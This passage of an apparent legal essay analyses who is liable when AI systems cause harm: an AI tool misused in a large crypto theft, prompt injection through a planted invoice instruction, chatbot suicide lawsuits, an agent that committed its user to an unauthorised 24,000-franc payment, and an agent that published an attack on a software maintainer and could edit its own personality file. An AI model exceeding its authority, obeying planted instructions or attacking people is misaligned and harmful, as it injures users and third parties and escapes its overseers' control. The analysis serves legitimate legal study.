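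Leaving an AI tool within a thief's reach is more like leaving out the car if the tool can only summarise meeting notes, and more like leaving out the bulldozer if it can change code or approve payments across a company.

### No negligence suit so far

The main American case over the Binance theft is a government action to recover some of the money. Prosecutors filed it on 23 November in the federal court in Washington, D.C., against more than $1.1 billion in USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar (Marquez, *Binance Hack*, 2026). Because the action targets the property rather than a person or company, the court will decide who is entitled to the money without having to decide whose carelessness let the thieves in. A court in Abu Dhabi has issued a separate order. *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports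 that the government had by then helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion.

As of early December 2026, no customer appears to have sued Binance over the theft, and Binance does not appear to have sued any supplier. Customers have little reason to sue while Binance keeps its promise to cover their losses. Some could complain that they couldn't withdraw money during the days the exchange was closed, but that is a purely financial loss, and their contracts with Binance would probably govern it.

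### The firms behind the tool

If Binance had refused to cover the losses, a customer could have sued it as the deployer of the AI tool. The crime would have been a poor defence because it was foreseeable. Exchanges guard their wallets mainly against thieves, this group had robbed other exchanges, and Constantin reports that Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats during the year. In *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Radcliffe quotes an expert who pointed out that the group's earlier hacks were smaller. That would not have helped Binance much, since courts don't usually excuse a defendant merely because a foreseeable kind of loss was larger than expected.

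Factual cause would be harder for the customer to prove. If the customer pleaded that Binance gave the AI tool too much access, the difficulty would be that the attackers had already spent four months inside or around the company and might have reached the two developers without the tool. The customer would do better to plead instead the broad permission that Segal mentions, if a narrower one would have stopped the theft whatever route the attackers took.

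Segal also describes the precaution of running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual computer instead of a work machine. This costs almost nothing and the possible loss is in the billions, so it is easy to argue that skipping it was careless. Binance could answer that it had such a rule and an employee broke it, but it would normally be vicariously liable for the employee's mistake. It would have a stronger defense if the employee was an engineer running a test while looking for another job.

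If another firm supplied the model inside the tool (the published accounts do not name one), it could reasonably say that its model worked properly and that Binance decided what the tool could access. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another firm builds it into a defective product, partly because the maker can't insure against every use.

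The claim is stronger if the supplier knew that its model would readily obey an intruder and still advertised it for work with sensitive systems. The supplier's conduct would then be careless because of the risk of an intruder. Binance's own security failings would probably reduce the supplier's share of the fault without removing the supplier from the case.

The maker of a connected service is further removed from the theft. It usually receives a request with valid credentials and no sign that a thief sent it. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports on a proposed class action that accused another exchange of enabling cryptocurrency thieves. A federal judge in California permanently dismissed the suit, ruling that the exchange's alleged lack of certain safeguards did not make it liable for the losses. A plaintiff therefore needs to explain why the service had a duty to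 protect that particular victim, not just list the safeguards it lacked.

That explanation is easiest when security is the service's purpose. Suppose an outside firm had built the system that approves transfers from Binance's wallets, and had carelessly set no limit on the amount transferred. Suppose also that a limit of $50 million an hour would have held until staff noticed the theft two hours later. With that limit, the thieves would have taken about $100 million. The missing limit would therefore be a factual cause of the loss of the other $6.2 billion, even though it had nothing to do with how the thieves got in.

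### "They would have got in anyway"

A developer's best defence to a claim over a theft like this combines two arguments. The first is that the attackers would have found another way if one AI tool had refused to help, because they were professionals, apparently backed by a government, who spent months on the theft and used mostly ordinary methods. The second is that the attackers chose their victim and planned the crime themselves, so the developer did no more than leave them one of many ways to commit it.

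The first point is a good one. To answer it, a plaintiff needs evidence of what would have happened if the tool had been safer, perhaps that the attackers had tried other routes and failed. Showing that the attack was foreseeable doesn't answer it. The 57 threats that Binance stopped suggest that precautions can work against such groups, though the attackers who failed may have been less skilled or less patient.

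The second point is weaker. A tool that can reach billions of dollars needs security because skilled thieves may target it, so their skill and planning do not take the theft outside the risk. English courts may be more lenient towards the developer if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right about independent criminals.

The crime can still reduce what an American defendant pays when the jury divides the fault. If a jury assigned the thieves 90 percent of the fault in a state with pure several liability, the defendant would owe only its own share, and the victim would probably never collect the thieves' share from North Korea. Under the Restatement volume on apportionment, a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Without this rule, a careless defendant would pay less when the criminal's conduct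 was worse. Not every state follows it.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

Criminals can also misuse an agent without breaking into anything. An agent may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, email or document that its user only asked it to read. Engineers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text and does not always tell them apart. Kai Greshake and colleagues described such attacks in a 2023 paper. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2023 and 2025 lists for applications built on language models.

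This publicity makes it hard to call such a crime unforeseeable. Suppose a company's agent reads and pays invoices, and a fraudster hides an instruction in one that makes the agent send $400,000 to the wrong account. Neither the agent's developer nor the company could have predicted the fraudster's exact words, but under the approach in *Hughes* they did not have to. The agent's following the instruction doesn't break the chain of causation either, because, like the waiter with the poisoned cup, it carried out someone else's plan without guilt.

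Foreseeability does not prove carelessness, though. If no developer can make an agent resist every planted instruction, a plaintiff can't win just by showing that one got through. The plaintiff has to identify an available precaution that would have stopped the loss. Here the company could have required a person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details. That precaution works even when the agent follows the planted instruction, so the plaintiff could prove but-for causation more easily than by proposing a better filter, which might have missed the same instruction.

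Public warnings also shift some responsibility from developer to deployer. If the developer told the company never to let the agent make large payments alone, and the company let it anyway, a jury would have an obvious reason to put most of the fault on the company. A vague warning that agents can make mistakes should count for much less, because it doesn't tell the company what to change.

A planted instruction is harder to classify when it causes a kind of harm that criminals do not usually seek. In the hospital example, suppose a stranger hid text in a referral letter and firm B's agent responded by doubling a child's dose. Few people have a reason to poison a child they have never met, so B could argue that it had to guard against theft of patients' data but not against tampering with a dose. The family has the better argument, because B knew that anyone who could control the agent could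 control the dose. The test under section 449 is whether the act was a hazard that made B careless, and an act can be such a hazard even if few people would want to commit it.

### Customers who misuse a model on purpose

The Binance hackers took over a tool that nobody had given them. Someone who signs up for a model and uses it to commit a crime is in a different position, because the developer chose to supply the model.

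Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. He also imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. Both models are but-for causes of the harm, yet Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that a developer should be liable just for releasing them. Courts have protected sellers of ordinary goods in similar cases, often by ruling that they owed no duty. A comment to section 19 of the Restatement gives the example of car dealers, who do not have to check that their customers have valid driving licences.

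Ramakrishnan's main concern is that a stricter rule would make models less helpful to everyone else. If a developer were liable whenever someone used its model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, it would have reason to make the model refuse such questions far too often. Under negligence, it is liable only if giving the answer was unjustified. Weil, who favours strict liability, would use subsidies to reward the benefits of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to have the model refuse risky questions, and that a subsidy for each useful kind of answer would be very hard to run.

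A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept it, because they have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. The current Restatement also excludes activities in common use. A dangerous ability might therefore escape the rule once enough developers offered it, which seems perverse.

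At the other extreme, some people in the industry, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, have argued that only specific applications should give rise to liability, not the models beneath them. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "indefensible", but does not settle how far their duty should extend, given how many kinds of misuse a general-purpose model makes possible. A developer can at least be liable in negligence for carelessly entrusting a highly dangerous model to the wrong people, even if the model has no defect. Developers can take the precaution of giving the most dangerous abilities only to customers they have vetted, as OpenAI has done with some of its cyber tools. If a developer carelessly skipped that check for a model that could break into company networks, a customer's break-in would be the very risk that made skipping it careless.

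The comparison with car dealers also has a limit, because a dealer can't monitor a car after selling it, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask for and cut them off. A court could hold that such a developer need not investigate every new customer, and still hold it liable for ignoring requests that plainly showed a theft in progress. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't watch or stop its users, so it looks more like the dealer. But it chose to give up that control, and it can't recall the model afterwards. Any carelessness would lie in the decision to publish, judged by what a reasonable developer would have known about the model's abilities at the time.

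## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the supplier of the model

In a growing number of suits over chatbots and suicide, the last person to act was also the victim, unlike a thief who misuses an AI tool to harm someone else. Older tort law usually held that a suicide ended everyone else's liability. The best known of these suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also raised the question of whether a supplier further up the chain can be liable, because the plaintiff sued Google for supplying the technology behind a chatbot that another company ran.

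### The order of May 2025

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. He mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges he was addicted within a couple of months. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with a character he had fallen in love with, and took his own life.

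Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, and they asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. When deciding such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim, so the order contains no findings about what happened.

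Judge Anne Conway began her analysis of duty with a Florida rule that nobody is liable for another person's suicide without a duty to prevent it. That duty usually comes from custody, as when a hospital confines a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that control over the app was enough. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and who can control that risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the defendants knew the dangers of human-like chatbots when they released theirs, and Conway found those allegations sufficient to support this duty.

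This is close to the broad category that Abungu wants courts to use for duty. It has little bearing on proximate cause, because under *McCain v. Florida Power*, the Florida Supreme Court case that Conway relied on, courts consider whether the specific injury was foreseeable when they reach proximate cause, after duty.

The defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Conway therefore treated the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from its design, such as the lack of age checks or characters that stutter and insist they are real people, but not to the extent that it came from the ideas the characters expressed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

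That is a but-for claim, and at trial Garcia would have had to prove it for each feature. The app was rated for ages 12 and up at the time, so an age check set at 12 would have let her son in. The missing check supports her claim only if a careful company would have set a higher limit. The characters' humanlike manner is a stronger candidate for a but-for cause, because she alleges that her son did not understand that the character was not real.

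Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, or whether the suicide was a superseding cause. Proximate cause came up directly only in the failure-to-warn claim. In Florida such a claim fails if the plaintiff never read the warnings or already knew the danger, and the defendants objected that Garcia had not shown any habit of reading them. Conway held that Garcia did not need to plead such a habit, and that it was enough to allege she would have kept her son off the app if she had known. The episode with the phone could have helped either side at trial, because it shows that his parents acted when they saw a problem but also that he got around them.

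The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, which would have blocked all the claims. Conway was "not prepared" at such an early stage to hold that the output is speech.

The parties settled before any court ruled further, and Conway's order does not bind other courts. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not immediately obtain the terms. Companies settle for many reasons, so the settlements are not evidence that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

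### Google as a supplier of parts

Garcia alleges that the founders worked on a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google, which refused to release it on safety grounds. They left in November 2021 to start their own company. Google sold that company cloud computing from May 2023, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders. The deal came about five months after the death and cannot have caused it, so the claim depends on what Google did earlier.

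Conway allowed it under the component-supplier rule in section 5 of the Restatement's volume on product liability. A supplier is liable if its part is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable for a sound part if it substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. For example, if a carmaker runs good brake hoses too close to the exhaust, the company that made the hoses is not liable unless it helped decide where to run them.

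Google would not have supplied a part if Character Technologies had only used technology like LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google provided specialised chips and cloud services without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this with a case about a company that had designed car seats together with a carmaker. The court in that case held that the joint design was not substantial participation, since most parts are designed to fit into something.

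Her reliance on the cloud services is the weakest part of the ruling. If the app could not run without Google's chips, the chips were a but-for cause, as was the electricity, but that does not show that Google helped decide how the characters would talk. Under a comment to section 5, technical services or advice about a part are also not substantial participation by themselves. The allegation about the model is stronger, because the model produced the human-like conversation that Garcia called a defect. Google maintained that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

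Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the other company's wrong, so carelessly ignoring warning signs is not enough. Google's staff had studied the danger that users would read too much into what its models wrote, and Conway thought one could infer from this that Google knew the app was defective. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court had rejected a claim that social media companies aided a terrorist group by giving it the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

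The order shows that a claim over harm from AI can survive a motion to dismiss under existing law. Because the case settled, no one learned whether Garcia could have proved her claim. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* therefore draws too much from the order when it concludes that existing law is flexible enough to handle harm from AI without new doctrines.

### A rented model inside another firm's agent

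Suppose a vendor rents a general-purpose model to a firm that builds an agent to remind elderly people to take their medicine. A man who has already taken his tablets insists that he hasn't. The agent agrees with him and tells him to take them, and the second dose puts him in hospital.

If the model agreed because its training had made it defer too readily to users, the man can argue that the model itself was a defective component. The vendor will answer that such deference is harmless in a writing assistant, and that the firm should not have relied on the model for medicine without checks. This is a good answer if the vendor did not know about the medical use, but a poor one if it advertised the model for health care.

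Suppose instead that the model was sound, but the firm's software deleted older messages to save money, so the model never received the message that recorded the first dose. The vendor is liable only if it substantially took part in the integration. It probably did if its engineers helped design the agent's memory, but probably didn't if it only published a manual and charged for use, even though the agent could not have worked without the model.

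A car seat maker's work ends when it delivers the seat, but a vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model while the agent is in use. This difference may come to matter, because the agent's builder may have tested one model carefully and be running another. If the new version causes the harm, the man has a better claim against the vendor, whether he argues that the new version was a defective part or that the vendor was careless in making the switch.

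In the hospital example, firm B's dosing agent is a part of firm A's prescription system. If courts treat such software as a product, B is a component supplier. If B's agent received the child's age and did not compare it with the weight, the family can argue that the part was defective. If the agent received only the weight, B will say that the part was sound because it calculated the dose correctly. B's liability may then depend on how the two systems came to be joined. If B's engineers had agreed with A's that the weight alone would do, B took part in the decision that made the whole system dangerous. If A had simply followed B's published instructions, B has a good defence. The company that trained B's model is safer still, since nothing was wrong with the calculation and it had probably never heard of A. (Firm C can't use the distinction, because a connector that confuses pounds with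 kilograms is defective on its own.)

The rule assumes that an engineer combines the parts. If A's agent finds B's agent in an online marketplace and connects to it by itself, neither B nor anyone else designed the combination. The family could still sue A for selling a system that adds parts without checking them, but B would escape the second kind of liability simply because the agents connected automatically. A court might reasonably ask instead what B did to make its agent safe for strangers' software to use.

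### Suicide as an intervening act

In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became insane and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so the railroad was not liable for it. Many later courts treated suicide as a superseding cause because it was deliberate, and some did so because it had once been a crime.

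Courts made exceptions where the suicide was hardly a free choice or where the defendant had a duty to prevent it. A hospital or jail with custody of someone must take reasonable care to prevent self-harm. Under section 455 of the second Restatement, a defendant whose carelessness causes insanity is liable for a resulting suicide if the person could not understand the act or resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that defendants who cause severe distress on purpose can be liable even if the victim could have resisted the impulse.

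Under the current Restatement, the exceptions matter less than the reason the conduct was careless. If a company builds a companion chatbot that responds badly to suicidal messages, its conduct is careless mainly because a user might die by suicide, so the suicide can't be a superseding cause. The result is less certain if the plaintiff complains only that the app was designed to keep children online for too long. Lost sleep and failed exams are clearly among the risks of that design, but a jury would have to decide whether suicide is too.

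Hart and Honoré's principle would not clearly protect the company either, because the principle applies only to acts that are free, deliberate and informed. If Setzer believed that a real person was waiting for him, as his mother alleges, he was closer to the waiter who does not know that the cup he carries is poisoned. The case would be harder if the user were an adult who knew he was talking to software.

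### Raine v. OpenAI and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son's messages, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that ChatGPT then helped him plan his death.

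OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI attributes the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" to his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It also cites its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to others.

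This is partly an argument about factual cause. California still asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, a test that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces to the 1991 case *Mitchell v. Gonzales*. The test is not much looser than the but-for test here, because the state's jury instructions generally exclude conduct that made no difference. The parents therefore need evidence that their son would probably have lived if ChatGPT had, for instance, ended the conversations. The 100 referrals help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT pointed him towards help, but they also show that the software could detect the danger. A careful company might have wanted it to do something else after the first few dozen referrals failed.

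OpenAI's use of "in whole" is a claim that Raine's misuse was a superseding cause. In a California product case, misuse is a superseding cause only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms of use weaken the claim, because a company has usually thought of the conduct it forbids. The claim is weaker still if OpenAI's monitoring flagged Raine's messages, as his parents allege.

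"In part" is the more promising argument for OpenAI, because even foreseeable misuse can count as comparative fault. California reduces the award only by the victim's share of the fault. In Florida, since 2023, a person more than half at fault for their own harm has usually recovered nothing. A jury in a case like Setzer's could therefore reject the superseding-cause argument and still leave the family with no award by assigning him 51 percent of the fault. A jury should judge a teenager's conduct by the standard of a careful person of the same age. Some courts also refuse to reduce the award when a hospital failed to prevent a patient's suicide, because self-harm was the danger it had to guard against. Some states use the same reasoning to make a careless defendant pay a thief's share of the damages, and it would help the Raines if OpenAI had a duty to guard their son against self-harm.

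OpenAI can dispute that duty by citing *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to send him to a psychiatrist. A chatbot has less training than a pastor and no custody of anyone. But the pastors had only failed to prevent a death, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made their son's death more likely. The ordinary duty not to injure people covers that without a special relationship.

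### Later suits against OpenAI and Google

Many families have since made similar allegations. A Lebanese father, Charbel Habib, claims that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son and romanticised death before the boy died in April 2026. Another father alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini drew his 36-year-old son, Jonathan Gavalas, into delusions that ended in suicide (O'Brien, 2026). The component-supplier rule doesn't apply there because Google ran the chatbot itself, but Gavalas's own choice is a more natural defence because he was an adult.

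Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the claims resemble those in earlier state lawsuits against Meta over teenagers and social media.

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve California suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits in the group. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes as central the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If the court agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims but can still sue for negligence.

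The other ruling came in *Lyons v. OpenAI* on 13 April 2026. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a state suit focuses on her death and a federal suit on his. It also reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit because he doubted that the state suit would settle every issue in it.

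He did not rule on causation, but the two suits make the doctrines unusually easy to tell apart. Both depend on the same conversations, so they will share much of the evidence on factual cause. The intervening act in Adams's case is another person's crime, and in Soelberg's it is his own suicide. If ChatGPT fed delusions that he could not resist, as his estate might argue, neither act was free enough to break the chain of causation under the older rules. If he knew what he was doing, his estate's claim becomes much weaker. His mother's may survive, because she had no part in the conversations and violence towards others can be among the risks of feeding a user's delusions.

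## The user who gives an agent an open-ended goal

Most AI lawsuits so far have named the company that built or ran the system. But the user also plays a part by giving the agent its task, and a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent may never have imagined what it would do. Two incidents from early 2026 raise the question of whether that user is responsible for the method the agent chose. Neither incident physically injured anyone, but the same question would arise if an agent's choice led to an overdose.

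### A speaking slot at Davos

In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes what the agent did while he slept. It looked for people connected with the event, messaged them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least some meetings over coffee. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it had also agreed, against Heyneman's original instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman did not have the money. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

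So Heyneman had authorised the search, the messages and the negotiation, and the agent added the price. His exact prompt is not public. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave built the agent, Tasklet, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that problems like this can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. If Heyneman had told the agent both to spend nothing and to get him in by any means, some of the fault would be his.

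His loss is uncertain. If a place at Davos would have cost him €4,000 anyway, the agent's promise was not a factual cause of that expense. The police also briefly arrested him after he left a gadget made by his startup in a hotel lobby. If he would have stayed at home without the agent's deal, the deal was a but-for cause of the arrest, but a misunderstanding about a gadget is not one of the dangers of letting an agent promise money.

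### An attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a request labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had written the request to give new programmers practice, and that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He turned the code down. The agent then researched him, published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, and posted a link to it under the rejected code.

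Six days later the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about the work. When the agent mentioned a comment from someone else, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on some angry reactions, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional" and left the agent running.

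The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can download and modify. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file, the "soul" document. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" that should not stand down when it was right. The file also barred it from being an asshole or leaking private information, but permitted everything else. Because the agent could edit the file, the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. If the operator directed the attack, the causal question is easy because the agent was just the tool the operator used.

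The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually when the commenters had followed a link to its blog without reading his account. Then the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to him that an AI had made up. The site later admitted this and withdrew the article.

If Shambaugh sued the operator for defamation, he would have to prove that the agent's post made false statements of fact, not just opinions, and that the operator was at least careless. Press coverage is an obvious result of a public attack, and one risk of publishing a false claim is that others will repeat it. But he would probably not recover from the operator for the invented quotations, because a reporter who publishes new falsehoods without checking them commits a separate wrong that has little to do with what made the post harmful.

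### Three ways of working with an agent

In *Acting with AI* (2026), Yiheng Yao of Stanford University uses both incidents to test a method for deciding who should be liable. Yao starts with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what it takes for people to act together. Each person intends that they do the thing together and has a plan that relies on the other's part. They respond to each other, stay committed, and know all this about one another. Yao does not think software can do this in the full sense, but an agent that takes feedback and divides a goal into steps imitates a partner well enough for people to trust it and watch it less closely. This is dangerous when the user believes they share a plan but the agent is following a different one.

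Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls every step, as with a calculator or search engine. In collaborative planning, the person and the agent divide the work. Either the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, as at Davos, or the agent makes a recommendation and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent takes up a goal that nobody gave it. Yao's example, based on the *Garcia* case, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm.

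One incident can contain more than one kind, so Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm. They would put four questions to the interaction log:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had received?
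4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation? An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences, or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

The case is collaborative planning if the harmful step was a means to the user's goal, even if the user never authorised that step. It is drift if nothing in the log connects the step to the goal, or if the agent was pursuing a new final aim. The fourth question determines whether the agent should have stopped and asked, and does not affect the category.

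### The matching rules for people

Yao matches each kind of interaction to rules that courts already apply. For pure tools, these are the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings.

Yao applies the rule on independent contractors, by analogy, to a user who sets a goal and leaves the means to the agent. A company is usually liable for the carelessness of its employees because it controls how they work. A homeowner who hires a roofer controls only the result, and so is usually not liable if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on someone. When an agent chooses a harmful method, Yao would not automatically hold the user liable, and would instead place liability on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom.

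When a person acts on an agent's advice, Yao draws on the rules for professionals who rely on specialists. A doctor may rely on a radiologist's reading but must question one that is plainly absurd. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Yao would put most of the blame on such lawyers if the software had labelled the citations as unverified and included an instruction to check them. If it had presented the invented cases as real ones it had retrieved, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information for others to rely on in their business). The pharmacist in the hospital example is in a similar position if the screen shows only a drug's name and a green tick.

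For drift, Yao uses the distinction between a detour and a frolic. If a delivery driver hits someone while stopping briefly for coffee, that is a detour, and the employer is still liable. If the driver takes the van to the beach for a weekend and crashes, that is a frolic, and the employer is not vicariously liable. Yao treats a drifting agent as an employee on a frolic. The user is no longer responsible for it, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a product that can abandon the user's plan without checking.

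Yao finds the most direct legal support for this approach in section 876 of the second Restatement, which covers people who act in concert. Someone can be liable for harm another person causes if the two act under a common design, if they knowingly give substantial help to the other's wrong, or if they give substantial help to a harmful result while breaching a duty of their own.

Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts shows that courts can assign responsibility within a joint activity, but it is of little use between a user and an agent. Its first two parts require a second wrongdoer, which an agent cannot be, and the third applies only to a user who has already breached a duty. The section is more useful between companies. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies closely resembled a claim under the second part.

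### The four questions applied

The first two questions are easy to answer in the Davos case. Heyneman gave the agent a goal, and sponsoring an event is a familiar way to get onto its programme, so this was collaborative planning. The third question is harder because the software evidently let the agent negotiate and make promises, but Heyneman's instructions apparently ruled this promise out, and Yao does not think a general request for access should cover a five-figure payment. On the fourth, the agent made a large financial commitment to a stranger while the only person who could confirm it was asleep. Yao would therefore consider holding the developer or deployer liable for letting the agent negotiate without limiting its spending or making it ask for approval. Heyneman might bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts.

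But the contractor rule does not fit this dispute very well, because it decides whether someone who hires a contractor must compensate a third party, and here the main loser was the user himself. Whether he owed the organisers 24,000 francs was a question of contract law, and the answer would probably depend on what the businessman could reasonably believe about the agent's authority. Any claim the user had against Shortwave would depend mainly on its terms of service, since the loss was purely financial.

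In the Shambaugh case, the second question has two plausible answers. The post served the assigned goal by pressuring Shambaugh to accept the code, and the operator had told the agent to blog about its dealings with other programmers. But nothing in the operator's account mentions attacking people. Yao divides the episode into stages. It began as collaborative planning, moved towards drift when the agent wrote the attack, and became collaborative again when the agent published it. Publication matters most because an unpublished draft does not damage anyone's reputation. The agent had permission to publish, since the operator had given it a blog and told it not to ask. It also crossed a high-risk boundary by publishing unreviewed claims about a real person.

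The second question is the weak point of the test, because a court can connect almost any act to a broadly described goal. On Yao's definitions, even the Hugging Face break-in would be an unauthorised means rather than drift, because the agents were looking for answers to their assigned tasks. A chatbot that encourages despair might be following an instruction to keep its user engaged. Courts would face the same level-of-generality problem they already have with foreseeability. How they classify an act matters because Yao makes the developer strictly liable only for drift.

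### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, with four requirements. An agent must describe any high-risk act and get the user's approval before doing it. When it gives advice, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During long tasks, and especially on sensitive subjects, it must check that it is still pursuing what the user asked for. Finally, the developer or deployer must keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. If the log is missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing records would have favoured the other side.

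Some coding agents already ask permission before they edit files or run commands. Yao objects that these checks are designed around technical risks and may not stop an agent from signing a contract or accusing someone of misconduct. According to The Star, Lee made a similar suggestion after Davos, that an agent should be able to draft any number of emails but need approval before sending one.

A jury could apply the first requirement without understanding how a language model works. The requirement also makes factual cause easy to prove in a case like Heyneman's. If the agent had needed his approval, the offer would have waited until morning, and he would presumably have refused to pay money he did not have.

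The same approval requirement might have changed nothing for Shambaugh. An operator who tells an agent to respond without asking may well approve a post without reading it, or switch the approvals off. If so, the missing approval step was not a factual cause of the harm. Yao recognises that people may get used to clicking through approval requests, and wants experiments on whether the requests work. Yao also says that if users deliberately choose an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning, their choice may increase their share of the fault or show that they accepted the risk. But acceptance of risk is a defence only against the user's own claim. Shambaugh had accepted no risk, so the operator's choice of settings should not reduce what he could recover from a developer, except under several liability.

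### Why the contractor and frolic rules fit badly

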